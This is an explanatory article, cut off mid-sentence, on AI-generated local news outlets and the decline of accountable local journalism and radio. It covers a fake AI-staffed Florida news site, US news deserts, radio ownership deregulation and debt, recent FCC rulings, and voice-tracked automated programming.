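# Synthetic local media and the loss of accountable local news sources

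## What makes a local news source accountable

Local news outlets are the newspapers, broadcast stations, websites and newsletters that cover the public affairs of one town, county or region, such as its council, courts, schools and roads. For most of the twentieth century, the people who ran them lived near their audience. Then mergers put many stations and papers under distant owners, software took over shifts that announcers used to work, and thousands of newspapers closed. More recently, generative AI, which produces text, images or speech on request, has made it cheap to run a station with no human announcer or a local news site with no reporter. The result can be a synthetic outlet, meaning a station, site or newsletter whose words or voices come mostly from AI, with little or no original reporting. Original reporting means gathering facts directly, by attending a meeting, interviewing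 someone or obtaining a record, rather than rewriting what others have published.

A news outlet is better judged by what anyone can do about its mistakes than by whether it makes them, because human newsrooms make mistakes every day.

### One wrong bulletin

An accountable source has a known owner, a named person responsible for its content, some presence in the place it covers, a process for correcting errors, and legal liability for what it publishes. A broadcaster also has a licence, which it can lose.

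Suppose a town council votes 4–3 to postpone a decision on closing the public swimming pool, and at seven the next morning the local radio station reports that the council voted to close it. The council clerk, who took the minutes, calls the station and reaches the news editor. Listeners know the editor's name because she reads the bulletin herself. She knows whether she sent a reporter to the meeting, so within a few minutes she can work out whether, for example, the reporter misheard the motion or someone who wasn't there wrote the story from the agenda. At eight she reads a correction, and many of the people who heard the first report are still listening.

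If she refuses, the clerk can appeal to someone above her. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US stations, publishes ownership records. The licensee, the company or person that holds the licence, is accountable to the FCC for everything the station airs.

Living in the community puts informal pressure on an editor to be accurate. Her children may swim at the local pool, and she meets councillors at the supermarket. She might question a mistaken report of a council vote before reading it out, because she knows that one member had been wavering for weeks. These ties can also weaken accountability, since an editor who depends on a few local advertisers may go easy on them. Most residents have no personal contact with local journalists. Only 23% of US adults have ever spoken with one, according to Coleman's *Local News Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on a December 2025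 survey by the Pew Research Center. The pressure presumably comes from a minority of clerks, councillors, head teachers and coaches who notice errors and know whom to ring.

Misreporting a vote is not by itself unlawful in the United States, and the clerk has no grounds to sue. If the bulletin had also said that a named councillor took money from a developer who wants the land, the councillor could sue for defamation, which is a false statement that damages a person's reputation. Officials find such suits hard to win, but the possibility of one still gives the station a good reason to make a phone call before airing the claim. That possibility exists only because the station has an owner with an address and some assets. If the owner is hidden, most of the other features of accountability are lost too, because nobody can overrule a stubborn editor or be served with court papers.

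The South Florida Standard had almost none of the features that make a local news source accountable. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), a Florida Trib investigation republished by the Miami public broadcaster WLRN, documents the case. The site posted about three stories a day under a fictitious editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. Its reporters were also fictitious. AI supplied the staff's biographies and headshots and recycled articles from real outlets. When a journalist wrote to the site, administrators who would not identify themselves replied that it had "no corporate owner". The Trib asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor, to read the site's source code, where he found links to an online reputation firm in Philadelphia. The firm's founder, Drew Chapin, then acknowledged responsibility, described the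 site as an experiment with search engines, and said he had set up 17 similar ones.

If the pool story had appeared there, the clerk could have sent an email, but she would not have known who was reading it. Nobody at the site would have attended the meeting, and any correction would have depended on the goodwill of an anonymous administrator. After the Trib started asking questions, the administrators removed the staff biographies and then the whole site. Taking down a site removes its errors but doesn't tell people who read the original article that it was wrong.

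### Automated, AI-assisted, AI-hosted and fully synthetic

Nearly all local media now involves software, and people use "AI" to describe quite different arrangements. The pool story helps to distinguish them.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What people still do | How the pool error could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Follows fixed rules: plays songs, adverts and recorded remarks in order, or drops scores and temperatures into set sentences | Write and record the words, or design the template | A host records the wrong line and the software plays it on schedule |
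| AI-assisted | Transcribes, summarises or drafts | Report the story, check the draft, publish it under a name | An AI summary of the meeting muddles the motion and the editor misses it |
| AI-hosted | Speaks as the presenter in a synthetic voice, often from a script that AI also wrote | Own and manage the station, choose the format, sometimes check scripts | The AI garbles a line from the council's website and the voice reads it out |
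| Fully synthetic | Writes, voices or illustrates nearly everything | Set up the outlet and collect any income | The AI rewrites another outlet's story and changes the result of the vote |

Voice-tracking is a form of automation in which a host, often in another city, records remarks in advance and software inserts them between songs as if they were live. A real person chose and spoke the words, but a listener who believed the show was hosted live by someone in the area may feel just as misled.

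The boundaries between AI-assisted, AI-hosted and fully synthetic outlets are not sharp. In AI-assisted work, a journalist reviews what the software produces before it reaches the public, but an editor who approves forty drafts an hour is hardly checking them, and her paper is then close to fully synthetic, whatever appears on its masthead. AI hosting replaces only the presenter, so a station can use a synthetic voice on its afternoon show and still send a reporter to council meetings. Its licensee is accountable for both.

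All four labels describe how a source is produced, which doesn't determine whether it is accountable. A fully synthetic newsletter could publish its owner's name and telephone number and correct its errors promptly, while a site written entirely by people can conceal who pays for it.

### How software writes a script and reads it out

A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To get a radio script, an operator or another program sends the model a prompt, such as a request for a cheerful forty-second breakfast-show script that mentions the rain and last night's council meeting. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the script is complete. Developers also train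 the model on example answers and ratings so that its output fits the instructions. No step in this process checks what happened at the meeting. If the operator pastes the minutes into the prompt, a current model will usually report the vote correctly. If the prompt contains only a headline such as "Council meets on pool closure", the likeliest continuation may be that the council voted to close the pool, whether or not that happened, and the script will read as fluently as an accurate one. Many systems can also search the web, but this helps only if somebody has published an account of the meeting.

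A text-to-speech system then turns the script into sound. It first expands shorthand into words, so that "4–3" becomes "four to three". A neural network trained on recordings and their transcripts predicts how the sentence should sound, including pitch, pace and pauses, and a last stage converts this prediction into an audio signal. The voice may be invented or cloned. To clone a voice, the system derives a numerical profile from recordings of a real speaker, sometimes less than a minute of them, and generates new speech to match. The system may well mispronounce a place name such as Cairo, Illinois, which residents don't pronounce like the Egyptian capital, unless someone supplies the local pronunciation.

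### How much local news has gone

Cairo is also in one of the parts of the United States with the least local news. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Medill Local News Initiative, describes a 130-mile stretch of five counties in southern Illinois that newspaper closures left this year with essentially no local journalism. The initiative is part of Northwestern University's journalism school, whose annual State of Local News report counts outlets in each US county. The 2026 edition found that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, 30 of them in Illinois. Around 5,400 remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004.

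The same edition counts 238 counties as news deserts, 26 more than a year earlier and the largest yearly rise in at least five years. The Medill Local News Initiative uses the term only for counties "without any source of professional, locally based news", as its researcher Zach Metzger puts it in *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Others also apply it to places with too little local news to cover their public affairs, and by that definition the problem is far bigger. In its 2025 edition, Medill found 1,524 counties with a single source and put the number of people with little or no local news at 50 million.

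Closures sped up less than the headline numbers suggest. The 170 closures cover about fourteen months, or roughly 146 a year, compared with the 136 that Poynter (2025), the journalism institute, reported from the previous edition. The number of news deserts can rise faster because a county becomes one only when it loses its last outlet, and the papers now closing are mostly small. Many had independent owners who were already struggling financially when the price of newsprint rose nearly 18% in a year, according to the Medill Local News Initiative. Others closed because an owner retired and could not find a buyer. Some 300 new outlets, most of them digital, have appeared over five years, but *The State of Local News 2025* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025) found that digital news providers were almost entirely in metropolitan areas, so they seldom open where the papers closed.

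Counting lost journalists is harder. Fortune (2025), covering the 2025 edition, reported that newspaper employment fell from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550 two decades later, but these figures include printers, drivers and advertising staff. For journalists alone, an older Medill count that WLRN repeats put the loss since 2005 at 43,000, almost two-thirds of the total. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) reports 7.8 "local journalist equivalents" per 100,000 residents, against roughly 40 in 2002. The index, which this coalition of publishers, unions and civic groups produces with the software company Muck Rack, weights each journalist by how often and how locally they publish. Its publishers warn that changes in method mean even year-to-year comparisons need care, so the comparison with 2002 indicates only the rough scale of the decline.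 In 77% of counties, the analysts found no education article that mentioned a local community by name in the first three months of 2026.

An outlet can have every feature of an accountable source and still fail to report on a local vote. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional daily, has three news reporters for an area that the Medill Local News Initiative compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, said of the county around Cairo that "no one's getting there routinely".

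Low accountability in local news predates AI, as does most of the loss of local news sources. The Medill Local News Initiative estimates that about 150 counties were already news deserts twenty years ago. The country had lost nearly 3,500 newspapers by 2025, and Poynter attributes part of the long decline to the consolidation of many papers under few owners. ChatGPT, which introduced language models to the general public, was released only in November 2022. AI may be adding to the damage now. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports that traffic to local papers' websites has dropped by 50%, and AI-written search answers may be partly responsible. But long before AI, radio companies passed off distant hosts as local, and operators of "pink slime" sites mass-produced websites that looked like local newspapers and hid a political or commercial purpose.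 AI has mainly made it cheaper to imitate local news. Chapin showed a reporter how an AI assistant, given a $10 domain name and a short prompt, could produce a "local news" site in 15 minutes, with staff and articles included.

### Who still listens to local radio

Radio has kept far more of its audience than newspapers have. AM and FM stations reached 87% of US adults each week in the first quarter of 2026, and 81% of those aged 18 to 34, according to Nielsen audience figures in Radio Ink's *Radio Tops TV, Smartphones in Latest Nielsen Reach Data* (2026). Radio Online's *Nielsen* (2026) reports a monthly reach of 93%, or nearly 242 million people. The weekly figures came through Katz Radio Group, which sells radio advertising and so has an interest in high numbers, but a separate survey found similar reach. Barrett Media's *84% of Americans Listen to AM/FM Radio Weekly, New FMR/Eastlan Data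 Shows* (2026) reports 84% of adults aged 25 to 64, down from 86% in 2024, with two-thirds of those listeners using a broadcast signal. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom found that 87% of adults listen to live radio every week, according to WorldDAB's *Audio remains the UK's highest-reaching media sector* (2026).

Reach overstates how much radio news people hear, because it counts someone who listens for a few minutes in the car the same as someone who leaves the radio on all day, and much of what both hear is music. In 2025, podcasts overtook talk radio in share of spoken-word listening time, 40% to 39%, according to Edison Research figures cited by the Pew Research Center (2026). Coleman reports that 52% of US adults get local news from a local radio station at least sometimes, down slightly from 56% in 2018. Just 8% prefer radio for local news. Much of the audience for a station's local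 news therefore probably tuned in for something else.

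## How ownership rules and debt concentrated local radio

Until 1996, federal rules kept every radio company in the United States fairly small. No company could own more than 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationwide, according to the FCC order that abolished the limit. Within a single market, meaning a city and its surroundings, a company could generally own no more than two AM and two FM stations. Many owners had only one or two stations and managed them in person.

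The Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996, removed the national limit on radio station ownership and set looser local limits based on how many stations serve each market. The FCC's *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025), a notice asking for comments on the ownership rules, lists the local limits, which still apply.

| Stations in the market | Most that one owner may hold | Most of one kind (AM or FM) |
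|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 8 | 5 |
| 30 to 44 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 to 29 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 or fewer | 5, and normally no more than half the market | 3 |

Broadcasters call the limits in the last column subcaps.

Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, later complained that Congress had left his agency no discretion over radio. The law was "specifically written to say the FCC can't get in the way", he told the trade magazine RBR+TVBR (2016). He said that Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, considered radio important as a political medium.

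### From 60 stations to 1,200

Owners started trading stations at once. Macmillan's *Radio Ownership*, a textbook chapter, reports that 2,100 stations and $15 billion changed hands in 1996, and that the number of owners fell from 6,600 in 1995 to about 4,400 in 2005. Senator Russell Feingold, who wanted tighter rules, gave lower figures at a January 2003 hearing, with about 5,100 owners when the Act became law and 3,800 seven years later (transcript in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Media Ownership*, 2007). By either count, the number of owners fell by at least a quarter.

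Far fewer people decided what stations broadcast, but the stations stayed on the air. *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation* (2017) puts the number of commercial stations at 11,011 by the end of 2003, up from 10,257 when the Act passed.

Clear Channel Communications grew fastest, from 60 stations in 1996 to over 1,200 by the 2003 hearing. Its purchase of a rival, AMFM, in a 1999 deal valued at $17.4 billion left it with more than 800, according to Radio Ink. Mark Mays, son of founder Lowry Mays and later the company's chief executive, was among those who lobbied for deregulation. By 2002, the company owned all six commercial stations in Minot, North Dakota, where a train derailment that year released toxic gas and made radio ownership a public safety issue.

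Station counts can understate a company's dominance because a 50,000-watt station in Chicago and a small-town AM station each count as one. Clear Channel could plausibly say that it didn't dominate radio because its twelve hundred stations were only about 9% of the national total. Feingold told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that two companies accounted for 42% of listening and 45% of the industry's revenue. Four companies held 86% of the market in Milwaukee, the largest in his home state. He also said that the number of African-American owners had fallen by 14%.

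### What sharing a staff saves

Suppose eight stations in one city have eight different owners. Each station employs 12 people at an average cost of $60,000 and spends another $330,000 a year on its tower, electricity, rent and music royalties. It sells $1.2 million of advertising, so it makes a profit of $150,000. Together the eight stations make $1.2 million. (These numbers are invented, and real stations vary widely.)

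One company now buys all eight, which the law allows in a market with 45 or more stations.

| Job | Eight separate staffs | One shared staff |
|---|---|---|
| General managers | 8 | 1 |
| Programme directors | 8 | 3 |
| Announcers | 32 | 14 |
| Journalists | 8 | 2 |
| Engineers | 8 | 2 |
| Advertising sales | 24 | 18 |
| Office staff | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 96 | 44 |

Moving into one building also cuts the other costs to $250,000 a station. Total costs fall from $8.4 million to $4.64 million, and profit on the same advertising revenue roughly quadruples to $4.96 million. The company may also be able to raise its advertising rates, because a car dealer who wants to reach local listeners has fewer competing sellers to bargain with.

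Some of these savings don't harm listeners. Eight stations don't need eight accounts departments, and two good engineers can look after several transmitters. But losing six journalists does harm them. If one of the separate stations had misreported the council's vote on the swimming pool, a rival might well have got it right, and the clerk could have rung that newsroom as well. With one shared newsroom, all eight stations carry the same mistake and one editor decides whether to correct it.

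The example so far leaves out the price of the stations. If the buyer paid $30 million and borrowed $24 million of it at 9%, it owes $2.16 million a year in interest, which it can easily afford while advertising revenue holds up. If that revenue falls by 30%, profit before interest drops to $2.08 million, $80,000 less than the interest due. An owner without debt could keep all the staff and still earn more than the eight original owners did between them. If advertising revenue falls by 40%, the indebted owner's shortfall is $1.04 million, and closing it through wages alone means dismissing 18 of the remaining 44 people. Those cuts may drive away listeners and, with them, more advertisers.

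The buyer could try to sell a few stations, but other broadcasters will have seen the same fall in advertising and will offer less.

### Debts the largest groups could not pay

In July 2008, the private equity firms Bain Capital and Thomas H. Lee Partners bought Clear Channel in a leveraged buyout worth about $24 billion, including the company's existing debts. In a leveraged buyout, the buyers borrow most of the price, and the company they buy has to repay the loan. The deal was badly timed, because radio advertising revenue in the United States fell by about a quarter between 2007 and 2009, and a growing share of local advertising then moved to Google and Facebook.

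The company renamed itself iHeartMedia in 2014 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2018, owing more than $20 billion. It emerged in May 2019 with $5.75 billion of debt, after its lenders exchanged most of what it owed them for shares and other assets.

Other large groups had also borrowed to make acquisitions. Cumulus Media, which had bought the successor to the bankrupt Citadel Broadcasting in 2011, filed for bankruptcy in November 2017 with about $2.4 billion of debt. Audacy, which had expanded by merging with CBS Radio when it was called Entercom, filed in January 2024 with about $1.9 billion. The three largest radio groups by revenue had all filed for bankruptcy in just over six years.

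Bankruptcy reduced the debts of iHeart, Cumulus and Audacy but did not restore their staffs. In January 2020, eight months after leaving bankruptcy, iHeart laid off hundreds of employees. It still owed around $5 billion in 2025. Cumulus lost its Nasdaq listing that same year. Audacy left bankruptcy with much less debt, about $350 million, and its former lenders became its owners. A listener with a complaint can still look up the licensee of an Audacy station, but the investors who ultimately control the station may never have listened to it.

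The cuts had causes other than debt. Financially sound stations lost advertisers too, and an owner with no loans may still dismiss announcers because it is profitable. Debt mainly prevented owners from accepting lower profits for a few years in order to keep their staff.

### Did mergers make radio more varied?

Economists had a reason to expect that consolidation could make programming more varied. Suppose 40% of a city's listeners want pop music and 10% want jazz. Two competing owners may both choose pop, because half of the pop audience is 20% of listeners, twice the jazz audience. A single owner of both stations gains little from a second pop station that draws listeners from the first, and may do better with one pop station and one jazz station.

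Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel tested this in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), which compared 243 US radio markets in 1993 and 1997. The Act had relaxed the limits by different amounts in markets of different sizes, which helped them separate the effects of mergers from other changes in radio. Consolidation reduced the number of new stations entering a market and increased the number of formats (programming categories such as country or news/talk) relative to the number of stations. They also found some evidence that the total number of formats rose. They inferred that owners spread their stations across neighbouring formats partly to leave less room for competitors.

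The Future of Music Coalition, an advocacy group for musicians, objected that format labels measure variety poorly. In *Radio Deregulation* (2002), it compared the song charts for different formats and found that they could share up to 76% of their songs. If a city with a "top 40" station gained a "hot adult contemporary" station, it had an extra format by Berry and Waldfogel's measure, but its listeners might hear many of the same songs. Feingold made the same complaint in the Senate and added that jointly owned stations shared their news.

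Andrew Sweeting's *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (2010) partly settles the argument by examining stations' playlists instead of their format labels. Companies that bought competing stations made those stations' playlists less alike, as Berry and Waldfogel's theory predicts. But the playlists also became more like those of stations owned by other companies, so variety across the market did not increase.

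None of these studies measured how much local reporting the stations did. A cluster could add a jazz station and a Spanish-language station and still send no reporters to council meetings, so even the most favourable findings are weak evidence that consolidation was good for local news.

### The case for larger owners

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the commercial industry's main lobby, says the limits now hurt local news. It argues that stations compete for listeners and advertisers with streaming services and technology companies that face no ownership limits, and that larger groups could spread the cost of local programming over more stations. NAB (2025) also denies that the radio limits protect small, independent owners. In comments to the FCC, a group of radio companies including Connoisseur Media and Townsquare Media added that Apple, Amazon and Google can afford to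 lose money on audio services that promote their other products. The International Center for Law & Economics' *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025) also opposes fixed limits, because competitive conditions differ between markets, and recommends that officials judge each merger under antitrust law.

The broadcasters are right about advertising. A shop that once bought radio spots can now pay to reach people within five miles on their phones, so a limit designed to stop one company from cornering local advertising is less necessary. But a music streaming service that takes listeners from the local station doesn't cover council meetings. The Media and Democracy Project, an advocacy group that filed comments with the FCC, argues that digital outlets with local news remain scarce. For a resident who wants a second account of a council vote, the other local stations and any surviving newspaper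 may be the only alternatives.

Larger groups can afford more journalists, but the ownership limits don't require them to hire any. In the eight-station example, rehiring all six journalists would cost $360,000 a year, about an eighth of the profit the group made after interest before its advertising fell. The owner will rehire them if news attracts enough listeners, or if she thinks it's part of the job. Radio companies have had thirty years to make this choice, and surveys for the Radio Television Digital News Association have repeatedly found that the typical US radio newsroom has one full-time journalist. This record doesn't show what would have happened under the old limits, since independent stations also lost advertising and might have closed, but it makes a promise that further mergers will pay for reporting hard to accept without specific commitments.

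### What the FCC and the courts have changed since 2025

The 1996 Act requires the FCC to review its ownership rules, now every four years, and to repeal or modify any that no longer serve the public interest. In December 2023 the agency finished its 2018 review and kept the radio limits, and broadcasters sued. On 23 July 2025, in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri v. FCC*, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld those limits and accepted the FCC's view that broadcast radio was its own market, separate from streaming. The court also struck down a television rule that had generally prevented one company from owning two of the four highest-rated stations in a market.

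The court also held that these reviews allow the FCC to loosen its ownership rules but not to tighten them. This part of the ruling drew less notice but may matter more in the long run. The FCC acknowledges that an appeals court in another circuit had earlier read the same provision differently. If the Eighth Circuit's reading prevails, a future FCC that wanted to restore a dropped limit could not do so through a periodic review. It would need another legal power or a new law.

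The FCC acted on television first, voting two to one on 6 August 2026 to repeal the national cap, which had generally stopped any company from owning stations that together reached more than 39% of US households with a television. Officials will instead judge large mergers one at a time. The FCC (2026) argued that streaming services reach over 80% of US adults and that broadcasters need similar scale to attract investment. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in a separate FCC statement that cable channels, podcasts and newspapers may reach the whole country.

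Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented on two grounds, the first of them legal. Gomez (2026) recounts in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the FCC raised its cap from 35% to 45% in 2003, and that Congress responded within months by ordering a cap of 39%. Congress also removed that cap from the periodic reviews, gave companies that exceeded it two years to comply, and barred the FCC from declining to enforce it. In her view, only Congress can undo these provisions. The majority replied that Congress had only told the agency to modify its own rule and had never taken away its power to modify it again.

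She also objected that the repeal would not help local stations. National groups already dictate much of what their stations air, she argued, and the decision amounts to "trading a squeeze from Big Tech for a squeeze from Big Media". The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 unless a court intervenes. Opponents have filed three appeals, according to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026), a digest that a Washington law firm writes for stations.

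The FCC will next consider local radio, with a vote scheduled for 17 December 2026 on a proposal to turn the limits on local ownership into baselines. A company could buy a ninth station in a large market if it showed that the purchase would serve the public interest. The proposal would also abolish the subcaps, so an owner could hold eight FM stations and no AM ones. Carr says the proposal will "encourage good deals" while letting the agency block bad ones (TALKERS, *FCC to Vote on Loosening Radio Ownership Caps*, 2026). McLane (2026), in *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December*, says it is almost certain to pass. Gomez's legal argument against the television repeal would be hard to reuse for radio, because Congress removed only the 39% cap from the periodic reviews and left the radio limits in.

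The agency has already shown how such a case might go. In November 2026 its staff let Draper Media own nine stations around Salisbury and Ocean City, Maryland, two more than the limit there. Eight of the nine are FM stations, twice what the subcap allows. The staff noted that Draper had expanded local news after earlier purchases, a benefit the NAB says scale will bring, and that two of the stations reached few of the market's listeners. An objector argued that the purchase would make it harder for smaller broadcasters to compete, but the staff rejected the petition for failing to raise specific problems with the application, the Vermont Association of Broadcasters reports. The objector could have won under a fixed limit by pointing to the number of FM stations, but a case-by-case rule requires evidence about the particular company's record, which small broadcasters and residents can seldom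 pay lawyers to assemble.

The definition of serving the public interest is still in dispute. *Connoisseur to FCC on Radio Deal Criteria* (Langan, 2026) reports that Connoisseur Media, which has also received a waiver, wants the FCC to consider competition from technology companies and add a sixth factor for "failing" stations. If failing stations qualify more easily, companies that loaded their stations with debt may have less trouble selling them to an even larger group.

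Broadcasters disagree about the subcaps. In its draft order, the FCC predicts a shift from AM to FM, Coats (2026) reports in *FCC Sees New Ownership Rules as Potential Lifeline for AM*. Salem Media Group, a Christian and conservative broadcaster, told the FCC that relaxing the subcaps would undermine its efforts to revive AM radio. The National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters warns of faster consolidation and fewer minority owners, Keys (2026) reports in *FCC to eliminate radio station ownership rules in December*. AM stations usually cost less than FM stations, so people without much capital have used them to enter the business. If large groups abandon AM, its stations may become even cheaper, but newcomers who buy them could also have fewer listeners.

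### Public radio loses its federal money

The ownership limits cover only commercial stations. The noncommercial sector, which includes public radio and many college and religious stations, grew while commercial owners were merging. *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation* counts 2,552 noncommercial stations at the end of 2003, up from 1,172 in 1985. Some public stations still employ a reporter in places where the commercial stations no longer do.

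In July 2025, Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion, two years of funding it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit that distributed federal money to some 1,500 local radio and television stations. The corporation laid off most of its employees that autumn, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. Supporters of the withdrawal considered public broadcasting politically biased and argued that taxpayers should not fund it and that listeners who valued it could pay for it themselves.

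Federal grants supplied about a tenth of the average public radio station's income. A large city station may be able to replace that with donations, since a station in Boston can ask hundreds of thousands of listeners. Small rural stations relied far more on the grants. KYUK in Bethel, Alaska, which broadcasts in English and the indigenous language Yup'ik, got about 70% of its revenue from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. It has no group of neighbouring stations to share staff with, and as a noncommercial broadcaster it may not sell ordinary advertising. For donations, it has to ask a town of about 6,000 people and the villages around it. Foundations pledged nearly $37 million in emergency support for public stations in August 2025, about 7% of one year's lost federal money.

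## How automation replaced live local hosts

In the eight-station example, the merged company kept 14 of the 32 announcers, and all eight stations stayed on the air day and night, for a total of 1,344 hours a week. Working 40 hours each, 32 people could host nearly all of those hours live, but 14 can host fewer than half. Playout software fills the rest with songs, adverts and recorded remarks in a set order, and the studio can be empty while it runs.

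### An hour with nobody in the studio

The programme director starts with a "clock", a template that sets what kind of item goes where in the hour. Scheduling software fills the music slots from the station's library under the director's rules, such as playing no artist twice in 90 minutes. Another program places the adverts, keeps rival car dealers out of the same break and records which adverts ran so the station can bill for them. The music and advert lists then merge into a log. The log for an invented evening hour might begin like this.

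| Time | Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00:00 | Station name and town, 10 seconds | A file that plays every hour |
| 7:00:10 | Local news and weather, 1 minute 50 | A newsreader recorded it at 5:30 |
| 7:02:00 | Song, 3 minutes 40 | Music library |
| 7:05:40 | Host's remark, 20 seconds | A host recorded it that morning in another city |
| 7:05:48 | Song, 4 minutes | Music library; its opening plays under the host's voice |
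| 7:09:48 | Host mentions Saturday's county fair, 12 seconds | The same host, in a version for this town only |
| 7:10:00 | Four adverts, 2 minutes | Advertising files |

Each music file has markers showing where the singing starts and where the song begins to fade. The playout software uses them to start the second song eight seconds into the host's remark, which she has timed to end just as the singing begins. If the hour runs long, the software drops a song or fades one early.

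A host who voice-tracks an hour opens the log on her computer, hears the end of one song and the start of the next, and records her remarks between them. If she works for several stations, she can record most remarks once and add a short line for each town. Engineers can also assemble local versions without her. ArtsJournal's *Local From Afar* describes how the presenter Carson Daly recorded introductions without knowing which songs they were for, and Clear Channel's engineers cut and pasted them into 11 countdown shows for cities such as New York and Detroit.

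Listeners may have no way to tell whether a host is local. The Wall Street Journal (2002) reported that in February 2002, a host on KISS FM in Boise, Idaho, told listeners he was "in the studio" with a pop duo, who said they had just been skiing nearby and praised the local scene. The host was based in San Diego. The Boise station had dismissed its own DJs and hired a college student to attend promotional events and tell the distant hosts what was happening in town, according to a summary of the article in Techdirt's *Redefining The Local DJ* (2002). Some people at Clear Channel thought this host went too far.

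Mistakes are also hard to correct in a recorded hour. If the 5:30 recording contains a false report that the council is closing the swimming pool, the software repeats it every hour until somebody replaces the file, and a council clerk who calls the studio to correct it gets no answer.

### Five hours of radio in one

A live four-hour shift takes a host four hours, plus perhaps another hour of preparation, but a host who makes four half-minute remarks an hour speaks for only eight minutes. Techdirt reported that voice-tracking allowed a DJ to record five hours of programming in about one hour. At that rate, a four-hour shift takes 48 minutes to record, and a week of round-the-clock radio takes under 34 hours, less than one full-time job. Some hosts recorded several days of remarks in one sitting, according to Hirschman (2004), in *Radio Consolidation*.

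Automation mainly saves the time hosts spend at the station while songs and adverts play. Live hosts use some of that time to answer the phone, so listeners can report a flood or an error in the news. Robert Short, a broadcaster from Syracuse, New York, described this work to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in 2003. Callers who had forgotten a song's title would sing it to him until he recognised it, and people at church or in the grocery store handed him announcements to read out. Lowry Mays of Clear Channel replied that a local programme director chose everything on his company's competing station in Syracuse, but a station with a local director can still have nobody to answer the phone in the evening.

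### Production hubs and the 2020 layoffs

Broadcasters extend the same saving from hosts to whole departments by using production hubs, where staff in one place schedule music, produce adverts and prepare logs for stations in many cities. An engineer told Radio World in 2020 that the Educational Media Foundation, a Christian broadcaster, was already sending the same programmes to all its stations and monitoring their equipment from near Sacramento.

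In January 2020, iHeartMedia, formerly Clear Channel, announced "AI-enabled Centers of Excellence" to serve all of its markets. iHeartMedia's *New Structure Will Enhance Company's Leadership Position* (2020) says that the centers would share programming, marketing and sales support, but gives little detail. Industry observers told Radio World that some smaller markets might keep only a sales team and no building. The FCC had made this legal in 2017 by dropping its local studio requirement.

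Layoffs began at once. RadioInsight's *What Led To This Week's Actions By iHeartMedia* quotes an internal memo that called "employee dislocation" the "unfortunate price we pay to modernize the company". iHeart would not give a total and said only that the cuts were relatively small for a workforce of 12,500. Radio World later reported that more than 1,000 people had gone and that the company's annual filing listed 11,400 employees.

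The Daily Herald's *iHeartMedia laid off hundreds of radio DJs. Executives blame AI*, a republished Washington Post story, reports that the company's software scheduled music, analysed audience research and mixed songs. It could not yet do a radio host's job. The most advanced system, from a start-up called Super Hi-Fi, blended songs, jingles and voice clips in seconds, and iHeart's DJs had helped to refine it by pointing out clumsy transitions. But iHeart used it only on its online stations, and people still recorded the voices. Monisha Mann, who lost her night show in Fresno, California, said the company was replacing live shows with AI and "another DJ in another state". Given the software's limits, DJs in other states are the more likely replacement.

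Jerry Del Colliano, a music-business professor and longtime critic of iHeart, called the layoffs ordinary staff cuts and "a bum rap for AI". The company's history supports him. It had cut more than 2,000 jobs in 2009, according to Hypebot's *iHeartMedia layoffs could top 1000*, and in 2020 it still had billions of dollars of debt. Radio Ink (2020) reported that iHeart expected the modernisation to save about $100 million a year by the second half of 2021, and Radio World reported that it had saved $50 million by the end of 2020. AI probably saved programmers some time in choosing music. Bob Pittman, the chief executive, told investors that it would free them for other work, and that quality would rise because distance was "no longer an issue in our business" and the company could use its best hosts anywhere.

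### How much radio is still live and local

No independent national count of live local hours seems to exist. In the Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?*, Daniel Anstandig, chief executive of Futuri Media, says that fewer than 30% of North American stations have more than one "live and local day part", meaning more than four hours of local programming with a live human host. He cites no source for this estimate, and a low figure helps his company sell AI hosts to broadcasters.

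Older estimates differ widely, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. At the 2003 hearing, Short disputed a claim that Clear Channel, which was defending itself before Congress, voice-tracked only 15% of its programming. Two years later, the broadcasters' union AFTRA, which represented the people losing work, put the share at up to 70%, according to The Nation's *Anyone Listening?*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which had no such stake, checked 13 FM music stations in its city in 2002 and found that only three had live DJs all the time, according to the blog post *Nothing is Real* (2002). However, some of the other ten used little voice-tracking, and one large city can't represent the whole country.

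Local news is better documented. Papper, Henderson and Mirabito (2025) found in *2025 Radio News Report* that 70.5% of the stations in their survey air some local news. This is compatible with Anstandig's estimate, because a station can run a two-minute local bulletin during an otherwise automated day.

### The Minot ammonia accident

At 1:37 a.m. on 18 January 2002, a freight train derailed just outside Minot, North Dakota, a city of about 35,000. Five tank cars burst and released about 146,700 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, which burns the eyes and lungs. The cloud spread over an area occupied by 11,600 people, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Canadian Pacific Railway Freight Train 292-16* (2004). Within four minutes, emergency operators were telling callers to stay indoors with the windows shut, which was the safest course. Everyone else had to rely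 on sirens, television or radio.

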